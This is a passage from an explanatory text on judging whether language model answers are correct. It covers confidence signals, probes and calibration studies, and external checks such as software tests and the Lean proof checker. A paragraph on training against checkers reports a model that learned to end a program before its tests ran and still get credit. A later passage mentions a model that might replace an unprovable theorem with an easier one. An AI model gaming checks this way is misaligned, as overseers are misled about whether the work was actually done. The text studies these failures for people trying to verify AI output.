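Wang describes self-evaluation as providing "zero information" about calibration, but when he tested three models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, higher confidence went with higher accuracy for all three. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. Confidence was a weaker guide to the size of the calibration gap, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.53 that weren't statistically significant for two of the three models. Correlations of that size aren't evidence that there is no relationship, though further tests on more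 models and benchmarks also mostly found no significant one.

Other signals that need no labels can help sort answers. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the filter that compares two answers to the same question cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to about 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. The filter used no labels, but the researchers needed them to measure how well it worked.

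Confidence can therefore rank answers usefully even when nobody knows how accurate they are. A ranking may not be enough for the pharmacist, who gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 9 from a wrong one. If the answers in which the model states 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, acting on them gains her an average of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 per question. If they are right only 80% of the time, she loses an average of 1.80 − 0.80 = 1.00 per question, even though they may still be the model's best answers.

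A few labels can be enough to distinguish two worlds with very different accuracy. If she checked 20 of the birthday answers, she would expect about 16 to be right in the first world and 10 in the second. If she chose the first world whenever at least 14 were right, she would be wrong less than 9% of the time in either world.

Small differences between very accurate models take far more checking to detect. Wang estimates that detecting miscalibration about as large as a model's error rate takes roughly as many labelled answers as the model gives per error on average, or about 1,000 for a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers. The pharmacist found three mistakes by checking a thousand doses. If the model's true error rate was 0.3%, her first 100 checks had about a 74% chance of finding none, in which case she couldn't yet have distinguished it from a model that was never wrong.

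## Signals of validity inside the model

The pharmacist could use a model better if some sign distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes. Researchers have looked for one in the probabilities of the answer's words, the model's evaluation of its own answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the network's activations.

Researchers usually judge such a signal by how well it ranks answers. Its score, known as AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect signal scores 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank incorrect answers higher. Calculating AUROC requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect, even if the signal itself doesn't use labels.

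### The probability of the answer

A model gives each token of its answer a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Long answers have low products, so researchers often use the average per token instead, which here is about 0.71. (They average the logarithms, so this is the cube root of 0.36.)

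*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two versions on five small open models with one to eight billion parameters (adjustable weights). The models took two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The total ranked answers better than the average in eight of the ten combinations of model and test. For Qwen-7B on the science questions, the total scored 0.753 and the average 0.555.

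The same kind of signal can fail on longer text. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on twelve models, found that token probabilities scored 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. The average token probability in false responses was within about 1% of the average in well-supported ones. Phalod's models may have done better because they chose from a list, where the right answer competes directly with the wrong ones.

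These results are consistent with pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. A true answer can also have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

### The model's own verdict

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied how language models judge their own answers. They gave a model a question and its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The signal is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". They found that these judgments can sometimes be useful. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer.

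A second look takes time and money, so it is worth having only if it adds something to the probabilities already available. Phalod tested this by asking each model to judge the answer it had chosen. On the science questions, this verdict scored 0.886 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.555 for the average token probability. Qwen-7B got 39.8% of these questions wrong, but only 12.1% of the half with the most confident verdicts. The total probability was nearly as useful without a second look, giving an error rate of 14.8% when used to pick the most confident half.

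The verdicts were much less reliable on common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's verdicts scored 0.667, while the total probability scored 0.742. TinyLlama's scored 0.363, so it was more likely to approve its wrong answers than its right ones. Rewording the request for a verdict raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B and was trained in reasoning, gave verdicts close to chance on both tests.

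One explanation is that a model can catch a slip in its reasoning by rechecking its work, but will approve a misconception for the same reason it chose that answer. Phalod considers this plausible but not established, because the two tests differ in several other ways.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Programs usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question several times shows whether the model answers consistently. The answers need to agree in meaning, not wording. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" four times out of ten, "It's Canberra" three times and "Canberra, in the ACT" three times. All ten answers agree, but a program that compares strings will count three different ones.

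Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the share of the probability in group g. For the ten Canberra answers, the entropy of the strings is 1.57 bits, but the entropy of the meanings is zero. If the model had written "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times, both entropies would be 0.97 bits. A program that compared strings would therefore rate the model that always answered "Canberra" as the less certain of the two.

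Agreement between a model's repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Errors got past Kalai and colleagues' two-answer filter because both answers were consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. As a model improves, its remaining errors may therefore be harder to find by asking again.

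All four types of detector in that paper had trouble detecting consistent errors. A probe that also used a second model's activations did better, because different models often make different consistent errors. The second model would not help if both models had learned the same misconception.

### Probes for correctness

The probes described earlier read the board position in Othello games from a network's activations. Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether an answer is correct, using answers labeled correct or incorrect and the activations recorded for each. They hope the network contains information about validity that doesn't appear in its answer.

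Some probes do well on standard benchmarks. In *PARALLAX*, two methods, SAPLMA and DRIFT, scored an average of about 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models. Five other methods that use internal states were close to chance on every dataset, even after the researchers repeated the tests with corrected official code. So the internal signal exists in some form, but many published methods do not find it reliably.

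A probe can also learn something specific to its training data. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset failed on others. For example, a probe trained on questions about capitals may have learned to recognise obscure countries, which would not help with questions about medicine.

### Searching for truth without labels

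Training a probe this way requires labels with the right answers, which people may not know for the hardest questions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed replacing the labels with the logical constraint that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no. If a network represents truth, its activations should have some property for one answer that they lack for the other.

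The method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question twice, for example "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions from one and the average for all the "No" versions from the other. Otherwise the probe might simply learn to detect the word "Yes". It then trains a probe that gives each version a number between 0 and 1. If p₊ is the number for "Yes" and p₋ the number for "No", training tries to minimise the average of

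(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)².

The first term is zero when p₊ and p₋ add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.1, the two terms total 0.01, whereas two values of 0.5 give 0.25.

Reversing the numbers, so that p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9, also gives 0.01. The method can therefore separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), researchers check the probe's accuracy and reverse its answers if it is below 50%, which requires labels. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that the original paper also described a way to identify the true group without labels, using claims joined by "and". Joining a true statement to a false one makes a false claim, so the group containing such claims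 should be the false one.

That solution works only if the two groups are the true and the false statements. Many other properties change when the answer changes from yes to no. Suppose a prompt mentions that Alice thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Exactly one of the two answers about Canberra agrees with Alice, so a probe that detects agreement with her can minimise the formula as well as one that detects truth. Experiments in 2023 showed that the method can pick out a character's opinion instead of the correct answer.

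Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this method and several others on harder data. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some of the methods needed no labels, and others learned from labels on an easy task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, and then had to judge harder ones. The researchers made the task more difficult in three ways:

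- They added features that might stand out more than truth. In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen without regard to which was correct.
- They made the training examples unbalanced. A method for detecting malicious computer commands might see 99% safe commands, or only safe ones.
- They mixed maths problems with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores in the middle.

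No method did reliably well on any of the three. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining several probes, or combining methods with and without easy labels, helped only partly. The researchers also used labels to choose which end of each unsupervised probe counted as true. Nobody could provide those labels for a task beyond human ability, and without them the methods might have done even worse.

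### Errors that come from association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, investigated what probes detect when they do succeed. They distinguish two ways in which a model can be wrong about a person. A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might still answer "Portland" when asked where she was born. A model might also answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because people mention him together with Chicago so often that the model has learned a strong association between them.

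The same association can also produce true answers. The paper's example is that Obama studied in Chicago, but this is also false. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught law in Chicago. The error doesn't affect the experiment, which asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 such questions to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then had to decide which errors came from association. Earlier research had found that a model recalls a fact about a person in three steps. The early layers build a representation of the person at the position of the name. The middle layers use attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text, to carry this information to the end of the question. The later layers then extract the answer.

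The researchers blocked attention from the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on who the person was. They called an error associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's figures were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

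Inside the network, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Their activations at the person's name were about equally strong, and their activations at the end of the question varied about as much from person to person. Unassociated errors had weaker activations at the name, and their activations at the end of the question formed a separate cluster.

The researchers then tested five signals. For each, they used 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors for training and 200 of each for testing, and repeated this with five random splits of the data. The table gives the AUROC scores for LLaMA.

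| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's scores were 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. For both models, agreement among five repeated answers scored about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

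The last row of the table shows that the number of people who look someone up on Wikipedia identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe, even though that number is unrelated to what the model answered. A probe could therefore score highly on such errors largely by detecting that the model had learned little about the person. This is useful, because a model with nothing to recall is usually wrong. But it only indicates whether the model is recalling something, and what the model recalls may be false.

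Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained it on 1,000 errors of one kind, with each answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It also refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

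The difference between the two kinds of error results partly from how the researchers sorted them. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They reply that associated errors and correct answers also look alike in activations that played no part in the sorting. The evidence shows that the signal reflects recall more than truth, but the activations may still contain some information about truth, because the best probe's score of 0.69 on associated errors is above chance.

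Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share was higher for the most-viewed subjects. Among roughly the least-viewed third of subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. If the probability signal kept its scores of 0.86 and 0.49 within each group, it would score about 0.86 on errors about obscure people but only about 0.75 on errors about famous ones. A developer who tested the signal on obscure people would overestimate how well it worked for the questions most users ask.

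These two models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may differ. In *PARALLAX*, the DRIFT probe's score on TruthfulQA was 0.59 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.808 for one with 72 billion. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, which are strong associations, so this is some reason to expect better detection in larger models. On HaluBench, however, size made little difference. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* also compared models of different sizes and found that they recognise a person or thing long before they have reliable facts about it. In between, a model has enough to recall something but often recalls it wrongly, which is when associated errors seem most likely.

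### Training a model to predict its success

The signals described so far are by-products of training for other purposes. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They used six open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

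The labels came from having each model attempt every problem five times and checking its answers against an answer key. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The study then compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the right decision, sometimes with an explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and decision, and gained a point if the decision matched the label and lost one if it didn't.

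Training a model to predict its own ability can change that ability. When the researchers trained models to output only the decision, their average performance on maths fell to 33.7% of its earlier level, and OLMo2-7B kept only 2.1%. With reinforcement learning, average performance stayed at about its original level. The researchers therefore retested every model after training and judged its decisions against what it could then do.

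The decisions were scored with macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two choices, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the same one. A perfect score is 1. Reinforcement learning raised maths scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89. Science scores improved less, to 0.57–0.69.

A model might achieve this by learning which problems are hard for every model. To check, the researchers compared decisions on 722 programming problems with the success rates of the model itself and of an unrelated one, OLMoE. After they controlled for OLMoE's results, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the model's own results instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. These correlations are modest, but they suggest the models had learned something about their own abilities. The training had included only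 maths or science, so the skill also transferred to a new subject.

Trained prediction was only slightly better than some of the older signals. On maths with Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers, 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer, and 0.75 for entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to write an answer first. When the problems Qwen3-4B was predicted to fail went to a much larger model, the two models together got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were chosen at random.

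A maths problem also counts as "solvable" here if the model gets it right only once in five attempts, so it has the same label as one the model always gets right. A user who asks only once could get a wrong answer even when the prediction that the model can solve the problem is correct.

### Noticing an error halfway

A model that noticed a mistake partway through a multi-step problem could go back and correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) summarises earlier research on whether models do this. Models asked to review their reasoning without new information often struggled to improve it, and some did worse than before. Tyen and colleagues found that models couldn't locate their own mistakes but could correct them when told which step was wrong. Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

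Theron examined why self-correction fails. Four open models, the largest with 14.7 billion parameters, made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they had to give percentages for their confidence in that step and in everything so far. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in each failed solution by comparing it with a correct one. Theron checked 30 of these decisions by hand, and Claude had picked exactly the right step in 28.

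In the 2,017 solutions with a mistake, the models' average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first wrong step. Confidence fell by at least ten points in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in no more than 1.6% of any other model's. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence had AUROC scores between 0.500 and 0.561. Position alone had higher scores, about 0.7, because later steps were more likely to come after a mistake.

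Theron then cut solutions off after the wrong step and replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%. With 10%, the models reached the right answer more often. Phi-4's success rate rose from 2.0% to 24.5%, and Qwen's from 21.2% to 27.5%. When Theron also prompted the models to recheck their work whenever confidence fell below 50%, Phi-4 reached 38.5%. The models could therefore recover from some of their mistakes if something made them recheck their work.

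The same change did harm when nothing was wrong. If the last step was correct, a stated confidence of 10% reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%, a loss of 13.0 points. After a mistake it gained 10.2 points. Suppose an alarm triggers this change, and a share x of its warnings are justified. The change helps on average when

10.2x > 13.0(1 − x),

which means that x must be above about 56%. Llama's own confidence, which barely distinguished wrong steps from right ones, would make a poor alarm. Theron tested ordinary chat models rather than ones trained to write long reasoning and backtrack, and those may notice more of their mistakes.

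### Calibration of recent models

As in the pharmacist's case, a signal can rank answers well and still give misleading percentages. Conversely, a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose among its answers. Phalod found that asking for a verdict sometimes improved the ranking but worsened calibration.

All the signals in this section are evidence about validity, but measuring the strength of that evidence and setting a threshold for acting on it require answers labelled as correct or incorrect. The measurements and threshold apply only to similar questions and errors. For example, a threshold that works for obscure birthdays may let through a mistake that the model makes every time.

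The usual measure of calibration groups answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap was 6.7 percentage points for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It was 14.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

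The same models can do worse on other tasks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had average calibration gaps of 12 points on a proof task, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 13. They were the best calibrated of the models tested, but none of them was well calibrated, according to the paper. GPT-5.2's gap was only 0.8 points in its highest confidence band, which matters more than the average to a user who acts only on its most confident answers.

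*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-5.6 Sol, which put nearly all its answers in the top band. In one condition, the 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. If the pharmacist's questions had the same results, she would lose an average of 0.71 per answer by acting on them, although the stated confidence implies a gain of 0.85. Accepting only answers above 90% would not help, because that would exclude almost none of them. Claude Fable 5 spread its stated confidence more widely.

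The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. The model then attempted them over about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were badly stated. They counted a solution only if the proof checker Lean accepted it, though some of the accepted proofs assumed geometric facts not yet in Lean's library.

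| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of the 87 remaining problems, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Saying 50% every time would have given a smaller average squared difference between the stated chance and the result. Part of the model's overestimate may come from the researchers asking only for problems with a stated chance of at least 50%, which selects the ones on which the model was most likely to be too optimistic.

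The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model gave 17 problems a chance of at least 75%, which implied about 13 or more solutions, but it solved only four. A mathematician with time to follow up only 17 problems would have found about two solutions by choosing at random.

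## Checking outputs against something outside the model

Khaitan and colleagues could tell that ChatGPT had overestimated its chances on unsolved maths problems because the proof checker Lean tested its solutions. Lean's result didn't depend on how confident the model was. Records, software tests, laboratory instruments and expert readers can check other kinds of output, but each covers only some of what a user might want to know, and each can be wrong.

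### Inherited constraint and live checks

Suppose a laboratory reports, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The figure comes from an assay (a chemical measurement) that the staff calibrate against samples of known composition. A language model that has seen many such reports might write the same sentence because 3.2 mg is a typical figure. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that the two sentences are true under the same conditions, so both correspond to reality if the sample does contain 3.2 mg of lead. If it had contained 5 mg, the model would still have written "3.2 mg", but the assay would probably have given a different figure, and if it hadn't, a later calibration might have exposed the error.

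The facts about lead do have some influence on the model's output. Chemists wrote many of the reports in its training text and had corrected their figures against real samples, so the figures the model is likely to produce partly reflect those corrections. This effect of corrections made before training ended is an inherited constraint. A live check lets a new discrepancy with the world change the output. Reynolds calls the first relation derivative answerability and the second live answerability.

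Training text passes on this kind of constraint only if its writers corrected it against the facts. Propagandists also revise their work, but according to how audiences react. A model trained on propaganda may reproduce its patterns as faithfully as those of scientific literature, but that doesn't make its outputs any more likely to be right.

Live checks belong to the deployed system, which includes any records, tools and reviewers in use for the task. Their effects may be short-lived. A chatbot may correct itself for the rest of a conversation after a user shows it a good counterexample, but its weights stay the same and the next user may get the original error. Stored notes can make the correction last longer if the system loads them in later conversations.

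### Five conditions for correction

A live route doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct an error. Reynolds gives five conditions that must all hold along the same route. The table applies them to the lead assay, and its last row adapts his example of a thermometer whose correct alarms everyone ignores.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail while the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Changes in the sample can reach the system | The program that writes the report reads yesterday's database entry instead of today's measurement |
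| Detectability | The system can compare its output with some standard | The assay has drifted, but the laboratory has no reference sample to test it with |
| Independence | The check doesn't simply repeat the original error | A second assay gives the same wrong figure because the staff calibrated both with one faulty reference sample |
| Attribution | The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response | A test shows that one of 200 readings is wrong, but not which one |
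| Uptake | The system can respond in time, in a way that improves the output | An alarm correctly reports that the assay has drifted, and the staff ignore it |

All five are matters of degree. Independence can make a large difference even between checkers that are equally accurate. Suppose the pharmacist's model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong, and that two checkers each judge 90% of the answers correctly. The first approves 60 of the wrong answers and rejects 40 of the right ones. The second approves only 10 of the wrong answers but rejects 90 of the right ones. If she gains 1 from each right answer she acts on and loses 9 from each wrong one, her total gains are:

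- with the first checker, 860 − 60 × 9 = 320
- with the second checker, 810 − 10 × 9 = 720

Without a checker, her total is zero. Reynolds therefore suggests measuring a checker's independence by how often it repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, and how often it objects to correct answers. A checker from another company could share the model's misconceptions, and one built on the same model might avoid them if it had better information.

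The predictions in this single-author preprint by Reynolds still need testing. One proposed test uses two sets of clinical questions, one with answers in published guidelines and the other requiring a current measurement from a patient. Searching records should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If searching records helped equally with both, that would count against his account.

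He acknowledges that a simpler theory makes the same prediction, since guidelines contain the information needed for one set and measurements contain it for the other. The five conditions would be more useful than this theory only if they better predicted the results of new combinations of systems and tasks. So far he has tried the comparison on simulated data, which can show that the method of analysis works but not that real systems behave as he expects.

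### Looking things up

A system that uses retrieval, which means searching records before answering, can show that a record supports its answer. A model relying only on its weights can't. But the search may use an outdated index, return only half of a relevant passage, or find a passage with similar wording about something else. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it runs but supplies nothing relevant to the answer, though the user still sees a citation.

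A system may also find the right document but miss a later change in its status, such as a retraction. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but any system that reads a paper without checking for a retraction notice can make this mistake.

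People can misread records too. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the claim relied on a website that listed the problems as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, said "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed. The search results were correct and useful, but they didn't support the announcement.

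Checking whether a cited paper exists is a much narrower task, and a program can do it on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news about faulty papers, describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit identified the papers involved, so it succeeded at what Reynolds calls detection and attribution, but uptake mostly failed. R&D World reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and that the corrections did not deal with the references.

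### Running code

A system that writes a program can run it, read the error message or failed test, and try again. Passing the tests shows that the program gave the expected results for the inputs tried, but other inputs may still expose a mistake. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests using only recent years would pass, but it fails for 2100.

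Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects and screened by human reviewers. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for that task. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks and found flawed tests in at least 59.4%, or about 82. It had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had perfect tests, about 16% of the set would be affected. Developers had therefore been comparing their models using scores that counted some correct solutions as errors.

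### Training against checkers

Developers also use checkers to train models. A model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each attempt, for example giving 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Good prose can sway a human rater, but it doesn't affect a calculator that checks a sum.

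While the checker is running, all five of Reynolds's conditions can hold, because a wrong answer changes the reward and the reward changes the weights. After training, only an inherited constraint remains. Suppose training against a calculator raises a model's accuracy at multiplication from 90% to 99.9%. A reliabilist might say that the model now knows its answers. But if it makes an error tomorrow, nothing will correct the error unless the system or a user runs the calculator again.

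The new case may also depend on something the checker never covered. A model trained to calculate doses from children's weights can learn to do the arithmetic very well, but this training doesn't enable it to check whether a nurse recorded today's weight correctly, which requires someone to weigh the child again.

A flawed checker can reward a model for the wrong behavior. If all the training tests used recent years, the faulty leap-year function would pass every one. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a more troubling case, in which a model in training learned to end a program before all the tests had run and still receive credit. The reward was verifiable in that a program had calculated it, but it didn't show that the model had done the task.

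### What a proof checker certifies

A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language, and the computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. This is the strictest check in common use, because it does not depend on a sample of test cases and it rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the writer is.

Lean checks the proof of a statement as written, but somebody has to judge whether the statement means what was intended. For example, "3 − 5" in Lean equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses this expression may have a valid proof even though its author meant −2.

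Such mistakes are fairly common even among careful people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems from the journal into Lean and reviewed the results. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 translations, which the researchers corrected before publication. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Contributors to another collection, FormalConjectures, had made 511 corrections for mistranslation by early October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements.

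*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system that checks a translated statement for added assumptions, omitted cases and weaker conclusions before anyone tries to prove it. The system then prevents later revisions from changing the statement. Otherwise, a model that couldn't prove the original theorem might replace it with an easier one.

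A correct formal proof may also differ from the written proof that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem now had a valid proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

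Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. The Lean result therefore assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that no program could always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve.

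How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to rely on. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately represents a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. A person who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code once experts have confirmed that it states the right theorem. But Lean gives no support to someone who uses the paper's sharper estimate in another proof.

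The human share of the checking can at least be small. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an argument by Kallel and El Louadi about another collection of AI-written results, in which the statements a person has to check are a small fraction of the full formal proofs. Reading a page of definitions carefully is much easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

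On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

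Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

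This is expected, since Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. But it is weak statistical evidence, because the three withdrawals come from one error, and a single error placed at random would have had roughly a 58% chance of being among the main results without a Lean proof. The main reason to trust the formalised results more is how Lean works, not the number of withdrawals so far.

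A manuscript's results can also be called "formalised" when only some of its claims have been formally proved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of related results from the release. It initially classified 19 as having a formal version of their main result, and five as having a formal version of only a companion result or supporting lemmas. In some of the 19, the inspected code covered only part of what the manuscripts claimed. Readers therefore need to check which of a manuscript's claims the accompanying Lean file proves.

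By late November, mathematicians were still sorting through the release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about results without a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

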